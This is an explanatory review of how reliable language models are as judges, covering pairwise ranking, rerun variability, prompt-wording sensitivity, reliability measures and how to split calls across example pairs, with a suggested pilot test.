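An item one unit stronger than another should win 73% of the comparisons between them. The program looks for the strengths that best fit all the verdicts, so a few contradictory ones have little effect on the result. It doesn't need a verdict on every possible pair. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) recommends a limited set of comparisons for collections of hundreds of items.

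Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that researchers overstate the importance of inconsistent comparisons. Most inconsistencies occur between items with neighbouring ranks, where a mistake barely changes the overall order. In a simulation and on two sets of texts with human ratings, measures of a judge's consistency were only weakly related to how accurately it ranked the texts. This is more reassuring for someone who needs a rough order than for someone who needs the single best text, because the closest rivals for first place are also neighbours.

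Users can combine scoring with pairwise comparison. With 1,000 texts, a judge could score them all and then compare only the top 20 in pairs. Comparing each pair in both orders takes 380 calls for the top 20 and 999,000 for all 1,000 texts. The best text still has to score in the top 20, and it may not if many texts tie at the cutoff. Averaging several scores per text would make such ties less likely.

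### Ranking research ideas

Research ideas are hard to judge because there is no answer key and experts often disagree. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) needed to pick the best from thousands of ideas written by a language model. They tested possible methods on 1,200 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, after rewriting them as project proposals. The models were poor at predicting review scores or acceptance directly. They did better at choosing between an accepted paper and a rejected one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time and GPT-4o 61.1%. Adding examples to the prompt did not significantly improve the results.

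To turn comparisons into a ranking, Si and colleagues ran a Swiss tournament, in which each proposal is compared with another that has a similar number of wins. Five rounds for 1,200 papers take 3,000 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 719,400. After five rounds, the top ten papers had an average review score of 6.42 and the bottom ten 4.69. This gap of 1.73 was the largest for any number of rounds they tried, and it fell to 1.30 after a sixth round, so part of it was probably luck.

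The tournament also produced ties, because a paper can have only zero to five wins after five rounds. Roughly one in 32 will have won every round, which makes about 37 papers with a perfect record. The top ten had to come from these 37, which the tournament couldn't rank against each other.

The judges did far worse on new ideas. Si and colleagues took the human and AI ideas from their study that expert reviewers had scored in the top or bottom quarter, and checked whether each judge put them in the correct half. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 53.3% with pairwise comparison and 51.7% with direct marks. GPT-4o got 45.0% and 50.0%. The reviewers' consistency was only 56.1%. All four of the models' percentages are multiples of 1/60, which suggests a test of about 60 ideas. If so, Claude got only one more idea right with comparison than with direct marks.

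*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor, shows some improvement. It collected more than 6,000 comparisons of AI-written proposals from 105 computer science researchers, then had 14 models judge the pairs. With ties counted as half right, the models matched the experts' choice of the better proposal between 59.5% (GPT-4o) and 72.6% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet came second at 68.8%, and guessing would give 50.6%.

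The experts agreed on 56.8% of the pairs that more than one of them reviewed, so a model that disagrees with an expert is not always wrong. However, the two percentages may count ties slightly differently. The models were weakest at judging which proposal was more feasible. Only three of the 14 matched the experts on more than 60% of those choices. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble spotting proposals that sound plausible but rest on weak methods.

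## Asking the same judge again

Running the judge again is an obvious way to check a ranking, but the overall result can hold even when many of the individual judgements change. Yorke demonstrated this with 500 coding and mathematics questions from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1 compared the same two answers to each question, one from GPT-4.1 mini and one from o3-mini. It judged each pair in both orders, each time choosing one of five verdicts that ranged from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Yorke averaged the two verdicts.

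GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 in three identical runs, on a scale where 50 out of 100 means the two models did equally well. But the outcome (win, loss or tie) changed from one run to another on 21.2% of the questions on average.

The score stayed steady because the changes nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in GPT-4.1 mini's favour and 49 against it. One step on the five-step scale equals 25 points on a single question, so 105 one-step changes in the same direction would have moved the overall score by about 5 points. A net seven one-step changes would have moved it by only 0.35 points. The score actually moved by 1.2 points, because some verdicts changed by more or less than one step and others changed in strength without changing the winner.

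Most of the changes were close calls. When one run ended in a tie, a rerun changed the outcome 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% when there was a clear winner. Only 2% of questions switched from one winner to the other, and the other changes were to or from a tie. Yorke had deliberately chosen two models with nearly equal scores, so most comparisons are probably steadier. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four judges at temperature 0. The share of verdicts that varied ranged from 0.13% for a Claude Haiku model to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reached about 40% on close calls.

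Small changes in a score can change a model's rank. When Yorke ranked GPT-4.1 mini among 27 other models using Arena-Hard's own scoring, it came 11th, 7th and 11th in the three runs. Rerunning a single judge can also make a ranking look more reliable than it is. Ayyagari checked 15 pairs of models whose order seemed predictable. The main judge put 12 pairs in the expected order in every rerun, but all four judges did so for only 8.

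A judge that changes its verdicts less often may also be less informative. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to give only a verdict, without reasoning, the share of outcomes that changed on a rerun fell from 21.2% to 5.6%, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. That prompt also left out several other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

### Steady marks that are wrong

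Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found low agreement between a judge's repeated marks for the same summaries. The marks also changed with differences in the prompt that would not affect a person's view of the text. But a judge can give a text the same mark every time and still mark badly.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models each mark 300 answers three times, on a scale from 0 to 100. The answers covered facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people marked the same answers, and Tiwari compared their average with the average of each model's three marks.

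| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the same mark all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with human marks | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Spearman correlation with human marks | 0.258 | 0.303 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average mark minus average human mark | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Llama's marks were more repeatable than the other judge's but less accurate. Its three marks for an answer had an average standard deviation of only 0.28 points, about a hundredth of its average error, so asking it more times would not have helped. Subtracting 23 points from every mark would bring them closer to the human marks but leave the ranking just as poor. Disagreement among the human markers can't explain the result, since the average correlation between two of them was 0.967.

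Both judges are small and old by current standards, and the answers came from a tiny version of GPT-2, so many of the answers were probably poor. A current model's scores would probably agree better with people's, but repeatability alone wouldn't show this.

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) describes a judge that was steady and accurate. The benchmark asks for lists of facts, such as the awards a film won. A program matches each item in a model's list with an item in the correct list, and GPT-OSS-120B decides whether the two agree. The model's list then gets an F1 score, which falls for wrong or missing items.

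Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had the judge score the lists from three models five times each at temperature 0.7. Depending on the model, between 86.3% and 89.9% of the 9,045 lists got the same score all five times. On a sample of 571 lists, the judge's scores correlated at 0.965 with scores based on human decisions.

The judge had a much easier task than Tiwari's judges did. It only had to decide whether a short item matched the correct answer, so it didn't have to tell a 60 from a 70. Many of the lists were also plainly wrong, and a list with nothing right in it is easy to score the same way twice. In a separate run on one model's answers, 39% of the lists scored zero.

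Tiwari's judges look better if repeatability is the only measure, but the comparison is rough because the studies used different scales, temperatures and numbers of runs. Scoring out of ten with a two-example prompt is closer to Tiwari's task, because the judge must weigh several qualities at once and usually has no correct answer to compare with.

### Sensitivity to wording and measurement reliability

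A judge can also give steady marks with one prompt and different marks after a trivial edit. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judges with four versions of each prompt. Besides the original, there was one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They analysed the marks with item response theory, which exam designers use to separate the difficulty of questions from the ability of pupils. Here each version of the prompt takes the place of a question, and each text takes the place of a pupil:

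probability of a mark of *k* or higher = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*θ* − *β*_*k*)))

The text's quality, *θ*, is the same for every version of the prompt. The threshold *β*_*k* is the quality at which a mark of at least *k* becomes more likely than not, and *α* describes how sharply the marks change with quality. Both can differ between versions, so if a typing error makes the judge harsher, for example, its thresholds rise.

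Choi and colleagues derived two figures from this model. The first measures sensitivity to wording. For each version, they calculated how much quality varied among texts with the same mark, then divided the standard deviation of those results across versions by their mean. They considered a value below 0.10 acceptable. The second figure is measurement reliability:

reliability = variance of the estimated qualities / (variance of the estimated qualities + average variance from uncertainty in each estimate)

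A value of 0.7 means that 70% of the total reflects differences between the texts and the other 30% reflects uncertainty about them. They took 0.7 as the minimum.

Judges often did well on one measure and poorly on the other. When they marked images, their wording sensitivity ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, well above the limit, but their reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96. When they decided whether replies in a conversation were understandable, their reliability was only 0.34 to 0.53. One Qwen3 model had a reliability of 0.53 on that task even though its wording sensitivity was just 0.03, meaning that small edits hardly affected its scores.

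More detailed instructions mostly reduced sensitivity to wording and did little for reliability. Lengthening the scale from three points to five improved reliability, which rose from 0.57 to 0.95 when GPT-4o scored how natural the replies were. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

Choi and colleagues treat low reliability as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) objects that reliability also depends on how much the texts differ. Suppose the estimated qualities have a variance of 0.7 and the uncertainty adds 0.3, which gives a reliability of 0.7. If the same judge marks texts that differ only half as much, the variance of the qualities falls to 0.175 and reliability to 0.37, though the judge is no worse. If almost every reply in the conversations was understandable, the lack of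 variation could explain much of the low result.

Zhu demonstrated the problem with an older reliability measure, which checks whether the separate points on a checklist rank answers consistently. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists and got 4.7% of its decisions wrong. Its verdicts scored 0.522 on the measure, and the correct verdicts scored 0.523. In simulations with the same error rate, the measure ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. A user can therefore compare two prompts by their reliability on the same texts, but can learn little about the judge from a single value.

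### Many calls with one pair of examples

If a user repeats the call with the same good and poor examples, the marks vary only because of randomness in the model's output. Repeating the call doesn't reveal how the choice of examples affects the marks, because that effect is the same every time. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary judges that each choose answer A half the time. One chooses at random on every prompt, while the other always chooses A on half of the prompts and always chooses B on the rest. Repeating any single prompt would make the second judge look perfectly consistent.

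Lowering the temperature can make a judge's dependence on the prompt harder to notice. Feng and colleagues had Qwen3.6 27B compare pairs of answers using 48 versions of the prompt. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, disagreement between two calls with the same prompt fell from 35% to 0.6%, but the variation between prompts rose nearly fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054 on their measure.

A low temperature turns a slight preference into a fixed verdict. Suppose that at temperature 1 a judge picks answer A 60% of the time with one prompt and 40% of the time with another. At temperature 0.2 these rates become 88% and 12%, and at temperature 0 the judge should always pick A with the first prompt and B with the second. The judge's preferences haven't changed, but each prompt now gives a consistent answer that contradicts the other's.

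A simple formula describes how much repetition can achieve. Suppose a user marks a text with *m* different pairs of examples and makes *k* calls with each pair. If the pairs and calls vary independently, then

variance of the text's average mark = *a*/*m* + *c*/(*mk*)

where *a* is the variance that comes from the choice of pair and *c* is the variance that comes from the call. Extra calls with the same pair shrink only the second term. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses a longer formula of this kind for the average score on a whole benchmark, with further terms for the questions and the judges.

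Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 marks between pairs and 0.7 marks between calls, so *a* is 0.25 and *c* is 0.49. The middle column of the table shows the standard deviation of the error in a text's mark.

| Pairs and calls | Error in the mark | Error that affects the order, if half of *a* is a common shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pair, 1 call | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 1 pair, 8 calls | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 2 pairs, 4 calls each | 0.43 | 0.35 |
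| 4 pairs, 2 calls each | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 8 pairs, 1 call each | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 1 pair, 100 calls | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Calling the judge eight times with the same pair of examples leaves an error of 0.56, and even a hundred calls reduce it only to 0.50. Calling the judge once with each of eight different pairs leaves an error of 0.30, for about the same cost as eight calls with one pair.

Using more pairs may help less for a ranking. Only the part of a pair's effect that differs from text to text can change the order, which is why the last column is lower. If a pair shifted every text's score by the same amount, eight calls with one pair would rank the texts as well as one call with each of eight pairs.

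This works only if every text gets the same pairs. If a program draws a new pair for each text, some texts get a pair that raises their scores and others get one that lowers them, which adds error to the ranking.

The 0.5 in this example is an assumption, and the real figure could be much larger or smaller. In the video study, scores could differ by 14 to 18 points depending on which single example was drawn. By contrast, Messing analysed a safety benchmark where the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the overall score, and the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8%. Messing varied the wording rather than the examples, but the result is a reason to measure the pair's effect before trying to average it out.

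The formula also leaves out any error that all the pairs share. If the judge overrates long answers whichever examples it is given, more pairs won't correct that. Adding other judges may not solve this either. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) warn in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that several models can agree for the same wrong reason, because they may have been trained on much of the same text. Finding a shared error requires marks from people.

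### A test for a two-example prompt

A user can measure all of this on a small sample before marking a whole collection. Messing recommends a similar pilot, in which the model marks every item with every version of the prompt and people mark some items for comparison.

The user would first draw about 60 texts at random from the collection. Two people would mark them separately, without seeing the judge's marks. The user would then choose four pairs of good and poor examples from outside the sample and put each pair in the prompt in both orders, making eight versions of the prompt. Running each version twice would give 16 marks per text, or about 960 calls in total.

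| Marks to compare | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Two calls with the same pair in the same order | Randomness between calls |
| The same pair in the two orders | Effect of which example comes last |
| Different pairs, averaged over orders and calls | Effect of the choice of examples |
| The average of all 16 marks and the human marks | Errors that repetition can't remove |

The variance between calls, *c*, is half the average squared difference between the two calls. If that average is 0.98, *c* is 0.49. The variance between pairs needs a correction, because randomness makes even identical prompts look different. Each pair's average for a text comes from four calls, so randomness alone gives it a variance of 0.49/4, or about 0.12. If the pair averages have a variance of 0.37, subtracting 0.12 leaves about 0.25 that comes from the pairs themselves. Feng and colleagues found that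 Qwen3.6 appeared more sensitive to the prompt than Gemma 3 before this correction, but less sensitive after it.

The user can find the part of the variance between pairs that affects the ranking by subtracting each pair's average mark over all 60 texts from that pair's marks. This removes any shift common to all the texts. If the remaining variance between pairs is small, one pair with several calls is enough for a ranking. If it is large, the user should spread the calls over several pairs. The same subtraction works for the two orders. If the order effect differs from text to text, half of the calls should use each order.

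Counting changed marks requires a baseline from rerunning the same prompts. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes changed, but about 20% changed when the prompts were rerun unchanged. The new instructions therefore accounted for only 6.7 percentage points.

The comparison with people should cover both the marks (QWK and the average difference) and their order (Spearman correlation). If the two human markers barely agree on an order, as with the physics essays, a low correlation with the judge is weak evidence against the judge. If they agree closely with each other but the judge disagrees with them, asking the judge more times won't fix the disagreement, and the user should try clearer criteria or another model.

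It is also worth marking the same texts 16 times each without examples. Comparing an average of 16 marks with a single mark would be unfair, since averaging alone raised accuracy by nearly 10 points in the chatbot study. If the marks given without examples agree with people's marks just as well, the examples aren't worth including.

Sixty texts are too few to settle small differences, because a correlation of 0.6 measured on that many has a standard error of about 0.08. Comparing two prompts on the same texts is somewhat more precise. Four pairs give only a rough idea of how much other pairs would vary, and Zhu warns that an estimate from three wordings of a prompt is imprecise. The best of four pairs will look better than it is on the texts used to select it, so a user who picks the pair that agrees best with people should choose it on half of the texts and check it on the other half.

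When marking the full collection, a user can call the judge more times for some texts than for others. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) tested a method that marks every text a few times, then gives more calls to the texts whose marks vary most. It kept the largest error in any text's average mark as low as the closest practical alternative did, with almost half as many calls. A user who only needs the best 20 texts could give the extra calls to those near the cutoff, because a text far below it is unlikely to reach the top 20 even if its mark is noisy.
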